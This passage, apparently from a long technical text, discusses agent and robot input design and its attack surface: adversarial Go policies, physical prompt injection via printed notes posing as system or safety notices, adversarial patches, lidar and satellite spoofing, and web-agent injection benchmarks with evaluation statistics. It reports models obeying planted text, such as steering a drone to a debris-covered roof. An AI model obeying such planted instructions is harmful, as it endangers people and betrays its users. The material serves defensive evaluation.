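The two are equal at p ≈ 0.27, and the runner does better by looking when p is lower. The calculation holds only for this adversary, since someone could train a new one against the blind runner.

### Go programs that saw the whole board

A Go program must see its opponent's moves, because the position of every stone matters. It receives the complete board, which nobody can falsify. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) nevertheless describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

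The adversary doesn't play Go well. In its best-known attack, it gets KataGo to surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. All the moves are legal and visible to KataGo. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

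Changing the input would not obviously fix this, since KataGo had every fact it needed and still misjudged the position. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. As with the pop-up defences, testers therefore need a new adversary for each version.

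## Choosing inputs for robots

A game's memory holds its true state, but a real kitchen has no such record, so a robot has to estimate where things are from its sensors. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a blue mug. Its designer could choose among these inputs:

| Input | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint state | Angles and speeds of the arm's joints | Everything outside the robot |
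| Object state | The mug's exact position and orientation | Anything the designer didn't list |
| Colour image | Colour, printing, outlines | Distance, except by inference |
| Depth map | Distance to the surface at each pixel | Colour; often shiny or transparent surfaces |
| Point cloud | Positions of visible surface points, often with colour | Hidden sides; fine detail if the software thins the points |
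| Object list in words | Names and rough places, such as "mug, left of the plate" | Shape and exact position |

An object list may be enough for a model that plans which object to move, but the arm still needs a precise position to grasp it, so many robots combine inputs. The model in *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) receives colour images, depth maps, the joint state, an instruction, the camera settings and a description of the robot's joints. Most vision-language-action models, which output movements directly, still rely mainly on 2D colour images, according to *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025).

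Software can compute a point cloud from a depth map. The sideways position of a point is

x = (u − c)d / f

where u is the pixel's column, c is the image's central column, d is the depth and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 600, a pixel 120 columns right of centre at a depth of 0.5 metres belongs to a point 10 centimetres to the right. The calculation is reversible, so by Blackwell's theorem an ideal agent would do equally well with either form. Trained robots often do not.

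### Joint and body state

Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, trained policies by trial and error for four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. They changed only the inputs and ran each combination ten times. On the three bodies that had to travel forward, policies given only joint readings and a motion sensor learned most slowly on average. Adding the body's height and velocity helped a lot, though a real robot would have to estimate both.

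Flags showing whether a foot was touching the ground made little difference, even though some hand-designed walking controllers depend on them. Adding the hopper's absolute horizontal position slowed learning considerably, while adding a clock or random numbers had no noticeable effect. Kim and Ha suspect that an input slows learning when it dominates the early stages but is irrelevant in the long run.

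They also offer a way to find inputs to remove. The designer trains a policy while randomly dropping inputs, then replaces one input at a time with random values from its usual range. If the score doesn't fall, the policy probably doesn't need that input. A later study of 110 simulated spacecraft agents, *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (2025), had similarly mixed results. Extra sensors improved the agents' inspection of another spacecraft, but a count of the points already inspected made it worse.

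### Colour, depth and point clouds

*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) tested whether agents benefit from explicit maps of a scene or can learn everything from pixels. The agents drove a car and rode a trail in *Grand Theft Auto V* and fought in *Doom*. Adding perfect maps of depth, object types and motion, plus surface colour in *Grand Theft Auto V*, roughly doubled success at driving and trail riding and raised the number of enemies killed in *Doom* by more than 20%. The depth and object maps helped most.

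Maps that a small network predicted from the camera images also helped, so part of the benefit came from the form of the information. Agents with maps did better than agents without them in new areas, but the two groups did almost equally well on routes they had trained on.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Point Cloud Matters*, compared colour images, colour with depth, and coloured point clouds. The table gives the best average over 19 simulated tasks for one type of policy, followed by tests on low-cost real arms:

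| Input | Simulation | Reach a cube | Pick up a cube | Fold cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32% | 60% | 5% | 65% |
| Colour and depth | 34% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Point cloud | 39% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

These figures combine the effects of the input and the network that processes it. On ten of the simulated tasks, Zhu and colleagues also gave all three inputs to the same network, PointNet. Its success rate was 45% with the point cloud, 39% with colour and 24% with colour and depth. The same distance information therefore lowered success when supplied as a depth map and raised it when supplied as points in space. Removing the coordinates from the point cloud cut success to 22%, while removing the colour cut it only to 38%.

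Point clouds can also make a robot less sensitive to changes in camera position. When the researchers moved the camera by 5 or 10 degrees without retraining, PointNet averaged 40% success, compared with 18% for the best image network trained from scratch. A second point-cloud network reached only 21%, so a designer should choose the input and the network together. PointNet also failed almost completely in some tests with altered lighting or image noise.

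The vision-language-action models of 2026 start from networks trained on huge numbers of flat images, which could change the result. *Any3D-VLA* (Fan, Deng et al., 2026) compared a basic colour-only version of one such model with four versions that added depth or 3D information in different ways, testing them on 95 simulated scenes. First-attempt success was 45.3% for the basic version, 56.8% with a depth map and 61.1% with a point cloud. The difference between the last two is only four scenes (54 against 58) and could easily be chance. The model also reached 55.8% with colour images alone when it had an extra image network pretrained to estimate depth. Better processing of the colour image thus provided most of the gain from a depth map, without a depth camera.

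Precise tasks may benefit more from 3D input. *See like a Robot* (2026) reports that adding pointmaps, images that store a 3D position for each pixel, raised one model's average success on four tasks from 37.5% to 70%. Its success at putting a peg in a hole rose from 20% to 65%. It also matters where the points enter the model. *PointACT* (2026) says that feeding them straight into the pretrained vision-language network may disrupt what that network has learned, so it sends them to the part that generates actions instead.

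### Missing depth values

Real depth cameras make small errors and leave holes, which are pixels with no distance reading. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) measured the errors and holes of a real wrist camera and reproduced each separately in simulation. Complete depth raised success at picking up a cube by 8 to 9 percentage points and at stacking cubes by 17. About half of the stacking gain may have come from the larger network used with depth input, since a constant depth map, which carries no information about the scene, raised success by 9 points.

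Noise made little difference to the benefit of depth, which still added 6 to 11 points in the picking task at 20 times the camera's real noise. Holes covering about a sixth of the wrist image removed the gain. The robot also received a flag for each pixel showing whether its value was missing, and policies trained with these flags learned to make little use of depth. Filling each hole from the nearest valid pixel and marking it as valid restored most of the benefit.

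The simulated holes were random blocks, whereas real ones often fall on shiny or transparent objects, so filling a hole on a glazed mug could give the robot the distance to the table behind the mug. A designer choosing a depth camera should still check how much of the target object it captures before paying for greater precision.

### Training with privileged state

A simulator contains the true state, and designers can use it for training without needing it on the finished robot. A teacher policy receives this privileged state, such as the exact position of every object, and performs the task. A student policy receives only simulated sensor readings and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. The designer then puts the student on the real robot.

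This helps because the teacher can master the task without also learning to see, and the student gets a correct action for every image. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun trained driving agents this way, using as the teacher the game's autopilot, which reads the internal game state and completed every training route. Each agent trained on 100,000 frames, about 3.5 hours of driving. The autopilot almost never made mistakes, so its recordings would have contained no recoveries. They therefore added a quarter of a second of random control every five seconds and trained the agents on what the autopilot did next.

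The method fails when the right action depends on something the student can't observe. Suppose the mug is behind a cereal box, 20 centimetres to the left or right with equal probability, and the camera image is the same in both cases. The teacher knows where the mug is and reaches around the correct side. A student that minimises squared error learns the average of the teacher's actions:

π(o) = E[a(s) | o] = ½(−20) + ½(+20) = 0

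The teacher reaches straight into the box because it already knows which side to reach for. A student without that information, if it can represent two separate options, would pick a side and be wrong half the time. It should move the camera and look first, but the teacher's recordings contain no examples of this because the teacher never needs to look. The designer can limit the teacher to facts the student could observe, or let the student continue learning by trial and error with its own sensors.

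Differences between simulated and real sensors can also cause failure. In experiments by Rasool and colleagues, policies trained on complete depth data sometimes did worse than colour-only policies once the depth data had holes. Simulated sensors should therefore have the same gaps as the real ones.

### Printed words that robots read as orders

A vision-language model that can read labels can also read planted instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. Three models planned the next move from photographs of the table, but no robot carried out the plans. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the item and basket that the note called for.

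| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes written to look like system, operator or safety notices worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. Spelling out the sorting rule in the command made matters worse, because notes that rewrote the rule then began to work. A harmless note never caused the attacker's outcome, so the wording caused it. The 5,670 trials include ten repeats of each case at the models' least random setting, so they provide less evidence than 5,670 independent trials would.

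In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. GPT-4o followed 77% of the notes it mentioned, and Qwen followed 21%. Better vision would not have prevented these attacks, because the models had read the notes correctly and treated them as instructions.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of printed signs on GPT-4o, using the camera of a small robotic vehicle facing an obstacle. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign nearby. In one explanation, the model noted that the vehicle could collide but still told it to proceed. The study had no neutral sign to show whether the wording mattered, but the model's explanation referred to the words. In a flight simulator, a drone always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign. When a sign on a debris-covered roof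 declared that roof safe, the drone chose it in 92% of runs.

Covering all text would stop such signs from working, but robots sometimes need to read. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm whose GPT-4o planner ignored a genuine handwritten warning that a toy had wet paint on it. In another demonstration, the same system refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. The models in all three studies are now old, so the reported success rates may not apply to current robots.

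### Patches and projected images

A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker computes to disturb a model's output. It needs no readable words, so covering text would not remove it. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch cut a real robot's success rate at putting a bottle in a pot from 72% to 12%, and at moving a toy from 58% to 8%, with 50 trials for each figure. The attacker needed partial access to the model and a recording of the start of the task.

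Patches can also work without such access. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch designed to transfer between models cut average success from 98% to 6% in simulation and to 40% in its physical setting. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), failure rates were 79% to 86% with patches made without access to the target model's internals, 39.5% with an ordinary patch, and 23.5% with no patch, so part of the damage can come simply from an unfamiliar object in view. In the same paper, a printed patch sent a real arm to a position the attacker chose and held it there. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch.

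Extra cameras do not necessarily help. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that an adversarial object reduced success by 14% to 19% when one camera could see it and by 31% to 40% when three could. It did more harm through wrist cameras than through the top camera, probably because the robots relied more on the wrist cameras.

An attacker could also project an image or show it on a portable screen, then remove the evidence. Burbano and colleagues describe an attacker who could use removable displays, but they used paper signs with the real vehicle. A projection changes a surface's colour but not its shape, so a depth sensor could expose a projected pedestrian on a wall, but not a projected lane marking, since real lane markings are flat too.

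### False lidar returns and position signals

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker at the roadside can send false pulses, usually in invisible infrared light. *ATLAS* (2026) distinguishes attacks that add points, which can make a vehicle react to a nonexistent object, from attacks that remove points and hide a real one. Neither requires access to the vehicle's model. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder to inject a chosen shape, but *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes removal attacks that don't depend on matching the timing.

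False returns can also distort a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which it may make by matching each scan with earlier ones or a map. In tests on real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, greater than the width of a typical lane, in three common positioning programs. Such attacks used to work mainly in places with few distinctive surfaces. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended them to city streets and indoor spaces, and disrupted a program that combined lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

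The same researchers then developed a defence that compares the speed and direction estimated from lidar with those from inertial sensors. If the two differ too much, it ignores the lidar and relies on the inertial estimate until the attack ends. The defence detected the position errors with over 90% accuracy.

Satellite positioning has a similar weakness, because the receiver relies on faint radio signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate. A vehicle can check satellite positions against its inertial sensors, but a slow attack may go undetected. Suppose the check raises an alarm only when the two speed estimates differ by at least 0.2 metres per second. A false signal that shifts the position by 0.1 metres per second stays below that limit and adds 3 metres of error in 30 seconds. A low enough limit would catch it but cause more false alarms, because inertial estimates also drift.

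### Does combining sensors protect a robot?

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, can help. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) compared object detectors that used both a camera and lidar with detectors that used only one of the two. The fused detectors were more accurate and held up better when an attacker altered the data from only one sensor. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) also describes fused systems as harder to attack.

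Accurate data from one sensor doesn't always correct false data from another, though. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, made a sensor-fusion detector miss objects by altering only the camera image. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid a car by adding a few false lidar points above it, without changing the camera image. Training determines how much weight each sensor gets, and it doesn't guarantee that the accurate sensor will outweigh the other. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicles, describes several ways false lidar returns can lead to a crash in systems where lidar dominates.

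One object can also deceive a camera and a lidar at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed new shapes for ordinary objects such as traffic cones. The new shape changes both the camera image and the lidar points, but to a driver the cone would look only slightly worn. In a miniature test with a 3D-printed object, both sensors missed it at 85% to 90% of positions. In a driving simulator, the vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attackers knew exactly how the detector worked, but their objects also fooled other fusion systems about 75% of the time.

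Suppose an attack makes each of a robot's two sensors miss an obstacle 10% of the time. Both miss it 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if one object causes both failures. A second sensor therefore protects best when the attacker can't fool it by the same means as the first, as with an inertial sensor, which doesn't observe the surroundings.

The rule for combining sensors also affects how a robot can be deceived. A vehicle that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle is harder to blind, but an attacker can stop it by faking an obstacle in just one sensor.

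### Who can write to a street

A stranger usually needs an account or an advertising slot to add text to a website. The site can record who posted the text, mark it as user content and delete it, and a harness can hide it from the planner. But anyone can tape a sign to a lamp post, and a robot's camera image doesn't show who put it there. However, a sign affects only the robots that pass it, while a web post can reach agents all over the world. The attacker also has to put the sign up in person and risk being seen.

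Robots on streets also have to follow some strangers' instructions, such as a road worker's sign. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication works only among a known set of people, such as a household. A warehouse owner could limit who enters and which signs the robots accept, but a city can't register everyone who may need to stop a vehicle.

A designer could let unverified text make a robot more cautious but never less. The robot would heed the wet-paint warning, and the drone would ignore the sign that labeled a dangerous roof safe. But anyone could then stop a robot with a piece of paper, as happened by accident with the artwork. None of these studies tested such a rule, so a designer would have to measure how often harmless text stops the robot.

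## Judging the choice by success and deception together

Suppose the designer of the shopping agent is choosing between the accessibility tree alone and the tree with a screenshot. A test has to measure how many more purchases the agent completes with the screenshot and how many more attacks succeed. The designer can then decide whether the extra purchases are worth the extra attacks.

### Changing only the observation

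The test runs the same agent once with each input. The model version, thinking setting, step limit, list of actions and tasks stay the same, and the harness resets the shop before every run. Both versions should be able to click by element and by coordinates, because otherwise the test would compare ways of clicking as well as inputs. The system prompt should differ only where it describes the input.

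The attacks have to stay the same too, since small changes to an attack can greatly affect how often it succeeds. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted persuasive text on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. One experiment used the same email task and 35 pairs of attacks that differed only in whether the text came with a button or a link. Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links. If one input had been tested with buttons and the other with links, this difference would have looked like an effect of the input.

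Each attack should then go through every channel that could carry it. An instruction to order a second mug could go in four places on the checkout page:

| Place | Tree alone | Screenshot alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-screen sentence | Reaches the agent | Does not | Reaches the agent |
| Photo's alternative text | Reaches the agent | Does not | Reaches the agent |
| Lettering in the photo | Does not | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent |
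| Visible review | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent, twice |

The combinations marked "does not" are worth a few runs as well, in case the harness leaks the text by another route.

The designer should report a rate for each place before averaging them. A plain average treats the four as equally likely, but on a shopping site where strangers can upload photos and can't edit the page, the lettering matters much more than the off-screen sentence. If the test leaves out a channel, the input that contains it will look safer than it is. The TRAP benchmark has only text attacks, because Korgul and colleagues had no practical way to produce adversarial images in large numbers, so it can't measure the added exposure to image attacks that comes with screenshots.

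### Correcting for agents that cannot do the task

The designer should pair each attack with a matching harmless task, as in the *Harness Matters* tests, and leave out failed attacks where the agent also fails the harmless task. For example, if the attack is a pop-up with a button that installs a program, the harmless task could be a pop-up with a button that the user has asked the agent to press.

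These invented results show how much the correction can change:

| Result | Tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 30 | 24 |
| Attack failed, harmless task completed | 150 | 56 |
| Attack failed, harmless task failed | 20 | 120 |
| Attack success over all 200 trials | 15% | 12% |
| Corrected attack success | 30 of 180, or 17% | 24 of 80, or 30% |

Over all trials the screenshot looks slightly safer. After the correction, its attack success rate is nearly twice that of the tree.

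In the TRAP results, Llama 4 Maverick probably looks less vulnerable than it is because it fails so many tasks. It fell for 17% of the attacks, compared with 13% for GPT-5, but it completed only 22% of the harmless tasks, compared with GPT-5's 89%. If each model's failed attacks were spread evenly over the tasks it could and couldn't do, leaving out those on tasks it couldn't do would raise Llama 4 Maverick's rate to about 48% and GPT-5's only to about 14%.

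The 48% is probably too high, though, because the harmless tasks in TRAP are the users' own tasks, such as summarising someone's profile, which are much harder than the single button click the attack requires. If an agent often completes the attack but fails the harmless task, the two tasks are poorly matched in difficulty.

Korgul and colleagues reduced the problem in another way, by choosing an attack goal that takes a single click. Nearly any agent that reaches the planted text can do that. But a click is only the start of most real attacks, so the test doesn't measure what the agent would do on the attacker's page.

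An evaluation also needs to record whether the agent completes the user's task in runs with attacks. In 639 of TRAP's 3,780 attack runs, about one in six, the agent met the planted text and then reached the 35-step limit. The agent didn't finish the user's task in those runs, even if the attacker gained nothing.

### What TRAP's comparison of inputs can show

Korgul and colleagues used the accessibility tree for their main tests. They report trying the tree, screenshots and page source, alone and combined, and noticing very small differences. They published figures for one pair of inputs, on a copy of Google Calendar with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

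| Input | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 9 of 104 (8.7%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Tree and screenshot | 11 of 105 (10.5%) | 9 of 105 (8.6%) |

They note that neither difference is statistically significant. That doesn't show that the two inputs are equally safe. The difference in attack success is 1.8 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.087 × 0.913 / 104 + 0.105 × 0.895 / 105) ≈ 0.041

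The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about −6 to +10 points. Attack success was 8.7% with the tree, so the screenshot could have cut it to about 3% or raised it to about 18%. A designer would probably choose differently in those two cases.

Even that interval is somewhat too narrow. The number of runs matches three calendar tasks with 35 attacks each, and 35 attacks on one task provide less information about other tasks than 35 different tasks would. Another problem is that the agent seldom completed the user's task with either input.

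Comparing the runs in pairs could have given a more precise estimate without any extra runs. Korgul and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. If both inputs faced the same attacks on the same tasks, the difference depends only on the attacks that succeeded with one input and failed with the other. If, for example, eight attacks succeeded with both inputs, one with the tree only and three with the screenshot only, the interval would run from about −2 to +6 points, roughly half as wide. The paper doesn't report the overlap. To allow a paired comparison, the designer of a new test should record the result of each attack as well as the totals.

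### How many trials a test needs

To detect a difference between two true rates p₁ and p₂, each input needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Telling 10% from 20% takes

7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

or about 200 trials per input. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680. A gap as large as the one between buttons and links, 46% against 6%, takes only about 15.

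Showing that two inputs are about equally safe needs a different calculation. The designer first chooses a difference too small to matter, say 5 points, and then needs a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely within that limit. With both rates near 10%, that takes at least 280 trials per input, and more if the observed rates differ.

A very small test can record no successful attacks even when the true success rate is high. If the true rate were 45%, all five attacks in a five-trial test would fail about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. So the zeros in *Not an A11y*, which ran five trials of each combination, don't rule out a rate that high. With no successes in n trials, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n, or 3% after 100 trials and 1% after 300.

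Repeating the same trial helps less than adding a new one, so 200 different cases are usually more informative than 20 cases run ten times each. A single run can't show whether an agent resists a given attack, since Gemini 2.5 Flash followed one calendar attack in one run and dismissed it as a distraction in another with the same set-up. The overall rate was much steadier, with totals differing by less than 3% when Korgul and colleagues ran a sample of 120 cases three times.

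### Weighing extra tasks against extra compromises

Suppose an added input raises task success by 15 percentage points. An attack appears on 1 visit in 100, it can reach the agent only through the new input, and the agent obeys it 30% of the time. Over 1,000 tasks with one visit each, the agent completes 150 more tasks and is compromised 3 times. The input is therefore worth adding only if the harm from one compromise is less than the benefit of 50 completed tasks.

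In general, the input is worth adding if

C / V < Δs / (a × Δr)

where C is the cost of a compromise, V is the value of a completed task, Δs is the rise in task success, a is the share of visits with an attack, and Δr is the rise in the share of attacks that succeed. If the agent already obeyed 20% of the attacks through its old input, Δr is 10 points and the limit rises to 150 completed tasks.

Suppose each completed purchase saves the user $1 worth of time. If the harness limits the agent to one order of at most $18, a compromise costs the user about as much as 18 completed purchases save, and the input is well worth adding. If the agent can spend $500 from a saved card, a compromise could cost as much as 500 purchases save, and the designer should leave the input out or lower the spending limit. Lowering the limit may be better, since it keeps the 15 points the input adds.

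The result is a rough estimate. With 300 harmless tasks per input and 200 attack trials, a measured gain of 15 points could be anywhere from 7 to 23, and a measured rate of 30% could be anywhere from 24% to 36%. The limit is about 20 completed tasks at the pessimistic end of both ranges and about 95 at the optimistic end. The $18 order passes at both limits and the $500 card fails at both, so the designer doesn't need a larger test for either.

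The frequency of attacks is much harder to estimate. The large web search described earlier confirmed about 15,000 planted instructions among 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly one in 80,000. At that rate, the limit would be 40,000 completed tasks, and almost any useful input would pass. But an attacker who wants to reach shopping agents will choose pages that shopping agents visit. For an agent that reads strangers' reviews all day, the web-wide average is probably far too low, so it would be safer to repeat the calculation with several frequencies.

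### Published results for browsers, desktops and tools

AI laboratories publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some cards give separate figures for each surface, or kind of environment the agent works in. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers four surfaces.

The first column of figures in the table comes from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. It gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The other columns give the share of single attempts that succeeded in separate tests. The coding and desktop tests used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack the test scenarios. The browser tests used attacks that people had developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

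| Surface | Benchmark, 15 attempts | Other tests, per attempt | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coding | 0.3% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Desktop | 4.1% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Not tested | 2.6% | 0% |

The desktop was the weakest surface in the benchmark, and coding was by far the weakest in the other tests. The ranking depends on the attacks and scenarios, so these figures can't show that agents are generally safer on one surface than on another.

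In the browser test with safeguards, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The safeguards inspect what the agent reads and can also block its actions. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

Newer models have appeared since. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. The card for Fable 5.2, reviewed in November in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also has a section on prompt injection. A buyer should check the card for the exact model on offer.

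### Why the laboratories' figures are hard to compare

When a safety classifier detects risky cybersecurity or biology content, Fable 5.1 hands the request to an older model, so some of the test results reflect other models. In the Shade coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, older models handled 16% of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes, a success rate of about 12%, compared with 0.9% for Fable 5.1. The 9.3% for coding is therefore a fair measure of the product in that test, but not of Fable 5.1 itself.

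A stronger attacker can also reverse the order of the models. Gray Swan trained a second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the rates for coding without injection safeguards, with thinking switched on:

| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and clearly less safe against the second. Both attackers had trained on the 40 scenarios they were tested on and had 200 attempts at each, which few real attackers could manage, so Anthropic treats the high rates as a stress test rather than a forecast.

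Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a desktop test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, eight would have reached that rate. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, so the 200-attempt rate can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone. For the same reason, 200 attempts at each of 14 desktop scenarios provide far less information than 2,800 independent trials would.

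Benchmarks with the same name change between cards. In July, according to The Decoder, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September card, the same model's rate is 4.8%. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the tests included the hand-over to older models. The September card also corrects an error in earlier cards, where some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking.

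Comparisons between laboratories are less certain still. In the September results, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. But Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection safeguards and, as far as Anthropic knows, tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include some safeguards. Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because these tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark.

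Choosing an observation space is difficult mainly because a change of surface alters the inputs, actions, tasks and attacks all at once. Anthropic's browser test delivers its attacks through both screenshots and page text, and the card gives only a combined rate. A designer deciding whether a browser agent should have screenshots would need a separate rate for each, along with the agent's success on matched harmless tasks.
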